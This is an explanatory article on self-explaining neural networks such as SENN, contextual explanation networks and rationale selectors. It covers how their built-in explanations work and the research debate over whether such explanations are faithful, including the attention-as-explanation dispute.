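# Self-explaining neural networks and built-in explanation modules

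## Three ways a network can explain its own prediction

A self-explaining neural network outputs an explanation with each prediction. The explanation may be a set of weights on named features, a highlighted part of the input, or a short list of words. More commonly, engineers train a network for accuracy alone, and a separate method then estimates what its predictions are based on.

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into one score for each possible class and predicts the class with the highest score. It receives the photograph as a long list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the correct labels on a large set of examples. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) splits a standard image classifier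 into three parts. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature lists, one per region. An averaging step collapses the grid into a single list. For each class, a final layer multiplies the entries of that list by the class's weights and adds the products to get the score. The final step is simple enough to do by hand, but the encoder is hard to interpret because it has millions of weights and its intermediate numbers have no names.

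A separate method computes a post-hoc explanation after training. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes two popular methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by blanking out patches of a picture, and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation. SHAP measures how much the output changes when a feature is added to various subsets of the other features, and averages those changes. Other methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes.

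Post-hoc methods explain networks that are already trained, so they don't affect accuracy, but their explanations can be erratic. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, added faint random noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The network's predicted probability moved by at most one part in ten thousand, yet the post-hoc explanations changed visibly. When a method blanks out part of an image, the altered image may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response may reveal little about the role of the missing part.

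Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that these failures all arise because ordinary training rewards only correct predictions. It doesn't require the network's internal numbers to break down into meaningful units, or the network to respond sensibly to a missing input. They propose building those requirements into training from the start. Ras and colleagues see the same appeal but note that training then has more to optimise, needs more computing power, and often depends on special labels that are hard to obtain.

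A network can have the mathematical form of a self-explaining model without explaining its predictions well. Boubekki and Clemmensen prove that a standard image classifier already has the form of a self-explaining model that compares parts of an input with "prototypes", or typical examples. If each class's final weights are treated as its prototype, the class score is the average match between that prototype and the regions of the image. But these prototypes represent their classes poorly. On three image datasets, the cosine similarity between a class's weights and the images of that class (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) averaged about 0.5, compared with roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for plain cluster centres. Whether a network explains itself therefore depends on what its numbers represent as well as on how its parts connect. The parts connect in three main patterns.

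### Explanation as weights

Linear regression multiplies each input feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the products. People find it easy to read because every feature makes its own separate contribution, with a sign and a size. A network can keep the sum and let the coefficients change from one input to the next:

> input → concept values and relevance scores → multiply in pairs → add up → prediction

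The network's prediction is a weighted sum of concepts, f(x) = θ(x)₁h(x)₁ + … + θ(x)ₖh(x)ₖ, where x is the input. Each concept h(x)ᵢ is a number for how strongly a feature is present in the input, and the features are meant to be ones people can understand. Each relevance score θ(x)ᵢ is the weight that concept gets for this particular input. The best-known version of this design is Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining neural network (SENN).

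In an invented example, a network scores medical scans, and a positive output means "malignant". It uses two concepts, "irregular outline" and "even texture". For one scan, the concept values are 0.8 and 0.5, and their relevance scores are 2 and −1. The contributions are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.5 × −1 = −0.5, so the output is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1.

A doctor can see from this that the network rated the outline as strongly irregular, which raised the score by 1.6, and the texture as moderately even, which lowered it by 0.5. The network favours "malignant" almost entirely because of the outline. The doctor can check this against the scan and disagree. If the outline is actually smooth, the value 0.8 is wrong, and so is the larger part of the case for malignancy. Without the outline's contribution, the score would be −0.5, which reverses the prediction. The scan affects the score only through these contributions,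 so they always add up to the score.

The explanation leaves out where the 2 and the −1 came from. A neural network computed them from the whole scan, and in SENN designs this is typically the larger and more complex of the two networks. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that a separate structure for contributions does not make them meaningful. Without further constraints, the intermediate values may encode spurious correlations or depend on tangled interactions between features. The contributions may also not add up to the full score. Steerling-8B, a language model built by Madsen and colleagues, splits each output score into contributions from concepts and a remainder that belongs to no concept. Their definition of an interpretable model requires the explanation to include the remainder.

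### Explanation as a filter

A network can instead discard most of the input before it makes a prediction:

> input → selector → chosen part of the input → predictor → prediction

One network, the selector, marks each word or pixel as "keep" or "drop". A second network, the predictor, predicts from only the kept part, which is called the rationale and serves as the explanation. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) gives the example of a beer review that rates the drink's look five stars. The rationale for that rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

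The design guarantees that the predictor used only those words. But the phrase doesn't show whether each word raised or lowered the prediction, or by how much. The reader can't tell whether "pleasant" counted for more than "ruby", or whether the predictor treated either word as a person would. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that the design shows what part of the input the predictor uses but not how it uses it. The selector also uses the entire review, and the explanation doesn't show how it chose the words.

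### Explanation as a second output

The loosest arrangement puts the explanation beside the prediction:

> input → shared layers → prediction
>
> input → shared layers → explanation

Training adjusts the shared layers to reduce the sum of two losses, one for errors in the prediction and one for errors in the explanation. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019) describes an early version, in which each training example has a label and an explanation, and one network learns to predict both.

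Sipper (2024), in *Task and Explanation Network*, offers perhaps the plainest case. The training data are about 118,000 photographs, each with labels for the objects in it and five captions by people. A standard image network gets two final layers in place of one. The first scores 91 object classes, the second scores 1,000 common caption words, and the top ten words serve as the explanation. For one photograph the network output the classes "cat, tie, bed" and the words "cat, tie, sitting, top, brown, black, white, striped, bed, close". In the better of two versions, about 64% of the top three classes were correct and about 54% of the top ten words occurred in the captions. (The first figure is harsher than it looks, since a picture with only one labelled object can score at most a third.)

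The words describe a cat on a bed fairly well, but they are a much weaker account of why the network output "cat". The people who wrote the captions were describing photographs and knew nothing about the network, so the second loss measures how well the words match the captions, not how well they reflect what happens inside the classifier. An engineer could delete the word layer after training without changing any class prediction. In either of the other two designs, deleting the corresponding part would leave the network unable to make a prediction.

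*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) ties the explanation more closely to the prediction. It trains an unrestricted predictor together with an "interpreter", a small network that takes some of the predictor's hidden layers as input, turns them into a few concepts and makes its own prediction from a weighted sum of them. A loss term pushes the two predictions to match. Keeping the networks separate is meant to preserve accuracy, because the predictor does not have to reduce its computation to a readable sum. However, the sum explains the interpreter's output, so when the two disagree on an input, the user gets an explanation for a prediction that the main network never made. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) also produces the prediction and the explanation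 from shared layers, but its training runs the network a second time to check whether the highlighted features are enough to preserve the prediction.

### Properties that come apart

People who call an explanation "good" may mean different things. They may mean that it is *faithful*, so it reflects what the model used to reach its output, or that it is *plausible*, so it looks right to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the explanation is faithful or the model is correct.

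*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses an imaginary system to show that explanations can be useful and often plausible without being faithful. The system highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon get better at spotting wrong answers, because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the right ones, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Unfaithful explanations could do real damage in a courtroom, where a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful reason for it, may be worse off than a judge who sees no reason at all. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that people can't check faithfulness by looking, since anyone who already understood the model well enough to judge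 would not need the explanation.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compared three kinds of text highlighting. Highlighted pairs of phrases scored best on most measures, but with a trade-off between agreement with the highlights people chose and performance on a common test of faithfulness, which measures how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted text is deleted.

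An explanation is *stable* if it changes little when the input changes little. An explanation can easily be stable without being faithful. For example, a module that outputs the same weights for every scan is perfectly stable but uninformative about any of them. Researchers disagree more about whether a faithful explanation can be unstable. Some count instability as evidence of unfaithfulness because they assume that a model which gives similar outputs for similar inputs must have reached them in similar ways. But if the model's computation changes sharply between two nearly identical inputs, a faithful explanation should change sharply too.

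An explanation is *local* if it correctly predicts how the output changes for nearby inputs. The explanations in the scan example can fail this test even though each one exactly accounts for its own scan's output. Suppose a second scan differs only in outline irregularity, which is 0.9 instead of 0.8. A doctor who trusts the weight of 2 expects the output to rise from 1.1 to 1.3. But the network computes new relevance scores for the second scan, and if these are (1.5, −1), the output falls to 1.35 − 0.5 = 0.85.

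Finally, an explanation is *causal* if changing the thing it names changes the output in the way it implies. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal number labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The explanation may perfectly predict the effect of editing that number, but part of the effect may come from gender, so the explanation is incomplete as a statement about sports and may not be causal for that concept.

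The explanations above have a fixed form and a defined place in the network. A language model's written description of its own reasoning differs from them because ordinary training does not require the text to match the computation behind the answer.

Researchers disagree about how much to trust built-in explanations. Some hold that an explanation is faithful by design when the network computes its prediction from it. More sceptical researchers treat the explanation module as one more learned function, whose output needs the same checks as any post-hoc explanation. Others argue that an explanation should make a definite, testable claim about the model, for example that certain features are enough to determine the prediction.

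## The view that an explanation used in the prediction is faithful by design

People who consider built-in explanations faithful by design argue that the prediction depends on the explanation. In a network that predicts with a weighted sum, the weights in the explanation are the ones that produced the score, so different weights would generally have produced a different score. A post-hoc method instead estimates which features mattered to a finished model. The estimate may be good, but the model's predictions would stay the same if the method returned different numbers.

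Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, object that post-hoc explanations are "never the basis for the predictions made in the first place". To show why this matters, they trained ordinary networks to classify handwritten digits and film reviews, then used LIME to explain the predictions in terms of a second set of features, to which they had added random noise. Even when these features were essentially pure noise, LIME's simple models reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly, so a user would have seen a convincing explanation based on features the networks never received. A contextual explanation network has to predict from the noisy features, and its accuracy fell as they added more noise or removed features at random. When a built-in explanation uses bad features, the predictions therefore get worse too, which alerts the user to the problem.

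The set-up puts LIME at a disadvantage, since it had to explain networks using features they had never received. But practitioners do something similar whenever they explain an image classifier by patches instead of pixels. The warning also works only if the network has to use the features, and Al-Shedivat and colleagues themselves found a way it can avoid using them.

Madsen and colleagues make a similar case for language models. Researchers often train a small classifier, or "probe", to detect a concept from a model's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Madsen and colleagues require two properties of a built-in explanation that a probe can't guarantee. The variables it names must be part of the computation that produces the output ("nativeness"), and it must predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries out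 the intervention ("agreement"). A sum meets both requirements exactly. In the earlier example of the medical scan, deleting the outline's contribution of 1.6 lowers the score by exactly 1.6. This guarantee covers only edits to the sum. If someone edits the scan, the network computes new concept values and weights, and the old explanation may no longer apply.

### From linear regression to SENN

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed SENN by starting with linear regression, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀. They valued this model because its inputs are measured quantities and each contributes separately to the output. They then made it more flexible in three steps, trying to preserve these advantages.

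The first step lets the coefficients depend on the input:

> f(x) = θ(x)·x

The dot in θ(x)·x means "multiply in pairs and add up". A deep neural network computes θ(x), which makes the model nearly as powerful as any other deep network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that, without further constraints, it is also no easier to interpret. For example, given any opaque network F with n non-zero inputs, each coefficient can be set to θ(x)ᵢ = F(x)/(n·xᵢ). Every feature then contributes F(x)/n, and the contributions add up exactly to F(x). The explanation is part of the computation, but it gives every feature equal credit whatever F does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require the coefficients to change little between neighbouring inputs, so that the network behaves like an ordinary linear regression around each one.

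The second step replaces raw inputs with concepts:

> f(x) = θ(x)·h(x)

Single pixels mean little to people, who recognise digits by their strokes and tumours by features such as irregularity or elongation. The concepts h(x) can be groups of inputs, expert-defined measurements, distances to typical examples, or features that the network learns. For a table with a few meaningful columns, an engineer can set h(x) = x.

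The third step allows other ways of combining the contributions:

> f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

The aggregator function g has to keep the concepts' effects separate, which rules out multiplying them together, and preserve the sign and relative size of each contribution. Addition meets both requirements, and the authors used it in all their experiments. When there are several classes, each concept gets one relevance score per class, and the explanation shows the scores for the predicted class.

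Their formal definition of a self-explaining model has five conditions:

1. The aggregator treats each contribution separately, with no interactions between them.
2. Increasing a contribution never lowers the output.
3. Near any given input, the relevance scores change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the concepts.
4. People can understand each concept.
5. There are only a few concepts.

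The explanation of a prediction is the list of concept values with their relevance scores. Linear regression fits this definition, and so do nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar known examples. A SENN is a model of this kind in which a neural network computes the relevance scores.

Only the first two conditions hold by construction, since an engineer can satisfy them by choosing addition. Training encourages the third but doesn't guarantee it. Whoever builds the model must judge how to meet the last two, because the right concepts depend on the task. The architecture therefore guarantees that the contributions produce the output, but their value to a reader depends mostly on the other three conditions.

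### Training the concepts and the weights

When experts can't supply the concepts, SENN learns them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want learned concepts to preserve the relevant information in the input, overlap little, and be immediately meaningful to people. They use a different method for each aim.

They train the concept network as an autoencoder to preserve information. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the input from the concept values alone, and training penalises differences from the original. They limit overlap between concepts by encouraging sparsity, so that most concept values should be close to zero for any one input. They give each concept a meaning by showing the user the few training examples with the highest value for it.

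In a SENN trained to classify handwritten digits using only a few concepts, the examples for one concept shared a diagonal stroke and were mostly 7s, and those for another were largely stylised 2s. Another SENN, trained on small colour photographs, misclassified a deer as a ship. In its explanation, a concept associated with blue backgrounds counted against "deer", so an engineer could respond by adding photographs of deer against blue backgrounds to the training data.

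However, the network supplies only a number and a set of pictures for each concept. A person has to decide that the pictures have "diagonal strokes" in common, and a different person may notice something else. The concept's name is therefore a post-hoc interpretation, even though its value is part of the prediction.

The relevance scores need their own constraint because they can change along with the concepts, as in the earlier example of the second scan, and so mislead a reader about how the output will change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a gradient penalty, which compares the actual slope of the output at each training input with the slope that the relevance scores would imply if they stayed fixed. Training reduces the difference between the two. On a conference poster, they describe their aim as a model that "not only looks like a linear model" but behaves like one locally.

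The full training loss has three terms:

> L_y(f(x), y) + λ·L_θ(f) + ξ·L_h(x, x̂)

The first term penalises wrong predictions, where y is the correct label. The second is the gradient penalty. The third penalises errors in rebuilding the input, where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The engineer chooses λ and ξ, which weight the second and third terms. A larger λ favours stable relevance scores but may reduce accuracy. Training adjusts all parts of the network together. None of the terms measures whether people understand the concepts.

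Ji and colleagues call SENN pioneering but note that later networks based on it depart from the original gradient constraint. Those networks keep the weighted sum, so their explanations are still used in the prediction, but they lack the term meant to make the weights behave like coefficients.

### Accuracy of the original SENN

Supporters of built-in explanations dispute the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate. The original evidence came from small networks and is now mainly of historical interest. On MNIST handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported 99.11% accuracy without the gradient penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried. This is a drop of only 0.41 percentage points, but it raises the error rate by almost half.

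On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, SENN reached 82.02% accuracy, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, a version of linear regression used for classification. The labels were risk scores from a company's proprietary algorithm, so the task was to imitate that algorithm, not to predict reoffending. Logistic regression is also a weak baseline. The comparison shows the benefit of letting the coefficients vary, but showing that SENN's constraints don't reduce accuracy would require a comparison with an unconstrained network.

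On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, SENN reached 78.56% accuracy, which its developers considered on par with other regularised networks of its size. Larger networks already did much better. A standard image network that Al-Shedivat and colleagues used for comparison reached about 91%.

### Contextual Explanation Networks

Al-Shedivat and colleagues proposed a related design, the Contextual Explanation Network (CEN), a year before SENN. A CEN divides its input into a context, which can be complicated, and a set of attributes that people understand. A neural network reads the context and outputs the coefficients of a simple model, such as a logistic regression. The simple model then makes the prediction from the attributes, and its coefficients are the explanation.

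A CEN predicted which groups of households in Uganda were poor, using satellite images as the context and 65 variables from a survey of living standards as the attributes. For each place, the network mixed its coefficients from a shared "dictionary" of 16 linear models, which keeps the explanations comparable and lets people inspect all the models. In practice it nearly always chose one of two models, one mostly for urban areas and the other mostly for rural areas. The two gave quite different weights to factors such as the reliability of the water source and the share of houses with walls of unburnt brick.

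The CEN was 81.5% accurate, compared with 75.7% for a single logistic regression on the survey data and 77.9% for a mixture of experts, a closely related model. The difference between the CEN and the mixture of experts is only about five of the 142 test cases, so the result is better evidence that the design can be readable than that it improves accuracy.

The explanations also helped the authors find a fault in medical data. When they used a CEN to predict the survival of seriously ill patients and plotted the coefficients over time, they found that one input variable directly recorded death in hospital. They removed it because it revealed the outcome the model was meant to predict.

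The CEN paper itself describes a serious failure mode. Suppose the satellite image alone reveals whether an area is poor. The network can then output one set of coefficients for every poor area and another for every other area, each chosen to give the right answer almost regardless of the survey. The prediction still comes from the simple model and the contributions still add up, but the survey variables barely affect the prediction because the coefficients already encode the answer, a problem called label encoding. An explanation can therefore be a necessary step in the computation and still mislead the reader about what the prediction depends on.

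As a remedy, Al-Shedivat and colleagues add a training term that favours coefficients from which the label is hard to guess. If the coefficients alone leave the label uncertain and the predictions are still accurate, the attributes must be contributing. They also prove a lower bound on that contribution, but it can rise above zero only if the remaining uncertainty exceeds one bit. A label with two possible values has at most one bit of uncertainty, so the bound gives no assurance for tasks such as "poor or not poor". For those tasks, they rely instead on estimates that the uncertainty was high.

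The problem also affects how to interpret the image results for CENs, which matched ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with error rates of about 0.7% and 9%. In both cases the context was the entire image and the attributes were a simplified version of it, so the context network had all the information it needed to classify the image by itself.

### Rationale networks and their guarantee

The rationale network of Lei and colleagues offers a different guarantee: words that the selector drops never reach the predictor. The authors define a good rationale as short and sufficient, meaning that the chosen words should lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. Nobody tells the network which words to choose. Training minimises a cost with three parts:

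> prediction error + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between keeping and dropping)

The first part makes the selector keep useful words, the second makes it keep few, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. Because each word is either kept or dropped, training can't adjust the selection smoothly. Instead, it samples several possible selections and makes those with a low loss more likely.

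Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, which could lead the selector to choose a remark about taste to predict a rating for smell. They therefore trained the network on reviews in which the ratings diverged more than usual. They tested it on about 1,000 other reviews in which people had marked which sentences concerned which aspect. The network kept 7% to 14% of the words, and the share that came from the right sentences was 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A network with attention, which gives every word a weight instead of keeping or dropping it, scored 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. These figures measure how well the rationales match people's markings, so they are evidence of plausibility, while the argument for faithfulness comes from the architecture.

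If the selector's choice stays fixed, rewriting the unselected words in the review can't change the prediction, because the predictor receives none of them. Attention can't guarantee this, because words with low weights still contribute a little and the internal representation of each word already contains information about its neighbours.

The guarantee holds only if the selection stays fixed. The selector reads the whole review, so changing a dropped word may change which words it keeps, and through them the prediction. Dropped words can therefore still influence the prediction, though only through the choice of words, which can itself carry information about the answer. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the predictor does with the words it receives. It applies only to this predictor, and a network that was free to read the full review might have relied on other words.

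Researchers still defend the design on the original grounds. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe its explanations as faithful because the predictor bases its output only on the rationale. Their own version uses the full text to guide the predictor during training but withholds it at prediction time to keep this property. They do this even though they report that such networks often choose poor or meaningless rationales when built on large pretrained language models.

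### Who defends the view now

Recent defences come largely from fields where someone may have to justify a particular decision. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), on credit and other financial decisions, and *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), on high-stakes decisions by institutions, both object that a post-hoc explanation remains separate from the model that makes the prediction. In computer security, *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) proposes a network that compares each case with typical examples of each class. The paper criticises post-hoc methods that alter inputs at random, because they can give inconsistent explanations.

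The most detailed recent case for tables of data comes from Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. They start with a foundation model for tables, a large pretrained network that can make predictions about a new table from labelled example rows without further training. Such models are accurate but opaque, so the authors use one to construct a linear rule and let the rule make the prediction:

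1. They fit one linear rule to the foundation model's predictions for the whole training table.
2. For each new case, they find up to 400 training rows that the foundation model represents as most similar.
3. They fit a second linear rule to the errors of the first rule on those rows.
4. They add the two sets of coefficients, and the combined rule scores the new case.

Across 386 evaluations, the method was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model. It beat CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, in 266 of them. It took about 27 milliseconds to predict and explain a case, while LIME took about 15 seconds to explain the same predictor.

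Eisenberg and colleagues note that the contributions add up exactly to the score for each class, but not to the final probability, which involves a further nonlinear step. The contributions also leave out how the features affected which similar rows the method chose and how it fitted the coefficients. A feature with a coefficient of zero may still have changed the prediction by changing which rows the method used.

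They also created artificial data in which they knew which features determined each label, and scored different methods from 0 to 1 on how well they found those features. Their method averaged 0.54, the best of the models with built-in explanations. Four post-hoc methods, applied to the foundation model, averaged between 0.60 and 0.71 and did better on all four tasks. The authors don't regard these as direct competitors, because post-hoc scores play no part in any prediction. That answer is reasonable for a bank that must account for its model's decisions, but less helpful to a biologist looking for risk genes, one of the uses the authors have in mind, who wants to know which features matter in the data. Even the right features may not be causes. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) favours interpretable models for high-stakes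 decisions but points out that a model trained to predict doesn't provide causal understanding, however transparent it is.

Madsen and colleagues defend the view with a much larger language model, Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. Its training data are labeled with concepts from a library of over 33,000. The part of the network that handles concepts contains 4% of the parameters. On average, the model scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Users can trace an output to concepts and strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

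Madsen and colleagues add that retraining can produce an equally accurate network that works differently inside, so post-hoc methods may give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Building in the list of concepts and the sum makes every training run produce explanations in the same terms. This makes the explanations easier to compare, but they may still disagree because the weights can differ from run to run.

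They also describe an interpretable model narrowly, as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", such as how much each concept added to a score. They don't claim that people can understand the whole network. Al-Shedivat and colleagues similarly conceded that every CEN prediction comes with an explanation, but the process that turns the context into coefficients remains uninterpretable.

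## The view that the explanation module is one more learned function to check

An engineer can design a network to predict with a weighted sum, but the weights are learned in training. Jacovi and Goldberg call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Sceptics accept that the contributions in a SENN add up to the score, but doubt how much a reader can learn from weights produced by an opaque network.

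### An opaque network chooses the weights

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted SENN to stay powerful even when its concepts are just the raw inputs, so they gave most of the capacity to the weight network, which computes the relevance scores. In their experiment on small colour photographs, the weight network had five convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, and three further layers, while the concept network had two convolutional layers and one further layer. In their COMPAS experiment, the concepts were the columns of the table, so all the learning took place in the weight network.

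The sum that a reader can follow is therefore a tiny part of the computation. In the earlier medical scan example, the doctor couldn't see why the outline's weight was 2. Irregular outlines may be especially informative in scans of this kind, or the weight network may have detected the mark of a hospital that treats mostly cancer patients and raised the weight for that reason. The explanation would look the same in both cases.

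The weight network can even do all the classifying. Suppose the engineer adds a third concept, "the image is a scan", which always has the value 1. The weight network can then copy any opaque classifier F by outputting the relevance scores (0, 0, F(x)):

> 0 × h(x)₁ + 0 × h(x)₂ + F(x) × 1 = F(x)

If F(x) is 1.1, the explanation is that the image is malignant because it is a scan. If F(x) is −0.9 for another patient, the explanation is that the image is benign because it is a scan. The concepts do not distinguish the two patients. The same problem can arise by accident in the many models that add an intercept, a term that belongs to no concept, if the network computes the intercept from the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede the general point, which is why SENN's training constrains the weights.

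### Many explanations fit the same prediction

A short proof shows that the prediction doesn't determine the weights. Take a network with f(x) = θ(x)·h(x), and let v(x) be any list of numbers for which v(x)·h(x) = 0. Adding v(x) to the relevance scores leaves the output unchanged:

> (θ(x) + v(x))·h(x) = θ(x)·h(x) + v(x)·h(x) = f(x) + 0 = f(x)

Such lists are easy to find. If the k concept values are not all zero, v(x) has k unknown entries and must satisfy only one equation, so it can vary in k − 1 independent directions. With two concepts, any multiple of (h(x)₂, −h(x)₁) satisfies the equation.

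In the scan example, the concept values were (0.8, 0.5) and the relevance scores were (2, −1). One possible v(x) is (−5, 8), because 0.8 × −5 + 0.5 × 8 = 0. Adding it changes the scores to (−3, 7). These and two other choices all give the same output:

| Relevance scores | Contribution of outline | Contribution of texture | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| (1.375, 0) | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
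| (0, 2.2) | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| (−3, 7) | −2.4 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

According to the first row, the network favours "malignant" because of the irregular outline, despite the even texture. The last row reverses the roles of the two features.

Two self-explaining networks can make the same prediction on every possible scan and still give opposite explanations. No accuracy test, however large, could tell them apart, and a training loss that only penalises wrong predictions does not favour either one.

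Supporters of built-in explanations can correctly answer that each explanation describes the arithmetic of its own network. But a doctor will probably also want to know whether a more irregular outline would raise the score. The two networks compute the same function, so they give the same score to every altered scan. A weight of 2 suggests the score would rise and a weight of −3 suggests it would fall, so at least one of the explanations is misleading.

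Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness rest on a more general assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it can give different explanations for models with identical predictions, as an unconstrained weighted sum can. The assumption is too strong in general, since two programs can sort a list correctly by different procedures. But the doctor's question doesn't depend on this assumption, because it is only about how the output responds to the input.

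Supporters can also answer that training may settle on sensible weights even though misleading ones are possible. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows that it sometimes doesn't. The paper studies a design for tabular data that uses the same weighted sum as SENN, with the raw columns as concepts and an intercept that depends on the input. It calls the model "severely underdetermined" and gives the example y = x₁ + 3x₂. At the point (2, 4), the true weights (1, 3) give 14, but so do the weights (7, 0).

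The original version of this design also penalises the total size of the weights, to keep explanations short. Hammer and colleagues argue that this encourages the network to put everything on one feature. Their example doesn't quite show this, because the weights (7, 0) total 7, while the true weights total only 4. But the weights (0, 3.5) also give 14, and they total 3.5. The penalty therefore favours a false explanation that leaves out the first feature. At any single point, it favours whichever feature has the largest value, regardless of that feature's true effect.

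Hammer and colleagues then trained the design on 2,000 artificial examples from a known function of two features. Its mean squared error on new examples was 0.0115, compared with 0.0100 for the true function, so it predicted almost as well as possible. At the point they examined, the true effects of the two features were 0.667 and 0.905, but the network's weights for them were −0.005 and 0.009, which would lead someone reading the explanation to conclude that neither feature mattered. Nearly all of the network's output came from the intercept.

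### The dispute over attention

The best-known argument about weights inside a network concerns attention. In the networks at issue, an encoder reads a text in both directions and turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects the word and its context. Attention gives the lists weights that add up to 1, and the network predicts from the weighted average. Researchers often shaded the words with the highest weights and presented the picture as an account of what the model relied on. Since the network uses these weights to compute its prediction, they seem faithful by design.

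In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ranked the words in each text by attention and by gradient, using ten datasets that included film reviews, news articles, hospital records and questions about short texts. They compared the two rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The averages were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, but rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. The difference is probably due to the main encoder mixing each word with its context, so that a weight on one word is partly a weight on its neighbours.

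They next shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed. The output often barely changed, even when a single word had received most of the attention.

Finally, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with a divergence score that can't exceed 0.69, and many of the weights they found came close to that limit. For one negative film review, the original attention fell mainly on "waste" and the alternative mainly on "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. The main exception was the diagnosis of diabetes from hospital records. When the network had predicted diabetes, moving the attention elsewhere did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the record were enough to identify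 the diagnosis.

The algebra is much the same as for the scan. In a task with two classes, the output depends on one number, and the average film review in the larger of the two review datasets has 179 words. The only constraints on the 179 weights are that they add up to 1, produce the right number and are not negative.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but raised two objections to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. A fair comparison would require a complete network that had learned to attend differently across the whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the demand that an explanation be unique, arguing that attention offers *an* explanation and that the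 existence of another doesn't make it false.

They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training networks that gave every word equal weight. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so they excluded those, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the other four, they trained rival networks, rewarding them for matching the original network's outputs while attending to different words. The table gives each network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The rivals shown are the most accurate ones with an average divergence of at least 0.4.

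| Task | Original attention | Equal weights | Trained rival | Rival's divergence (limit 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

Training can therefore produce very different attention with little or no loss of accuracy, which supports Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title would lead a reader to expect. Another rival for the full film reviews reached a divergence of 0.615 and still scored 0.905. On the diabetes task, however, a divergence of 0.646 brought the score down to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that, for a given change in the output, training could not shift attention nearly as far as the search on individual texts had.

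Their best evidence in favour of attention comes from a different test. They trained a simple network that scores each word without seeing its context, and compared its results under different sets of attention weights. On the full film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival's. The original weights therefore mark words that are informative about the task. But the rival network itself scored 0.905, so a network can predict well without attending to the most informative words. The test shows that attention weights can be useful to another model, but not that the original network relied on the words they mark.

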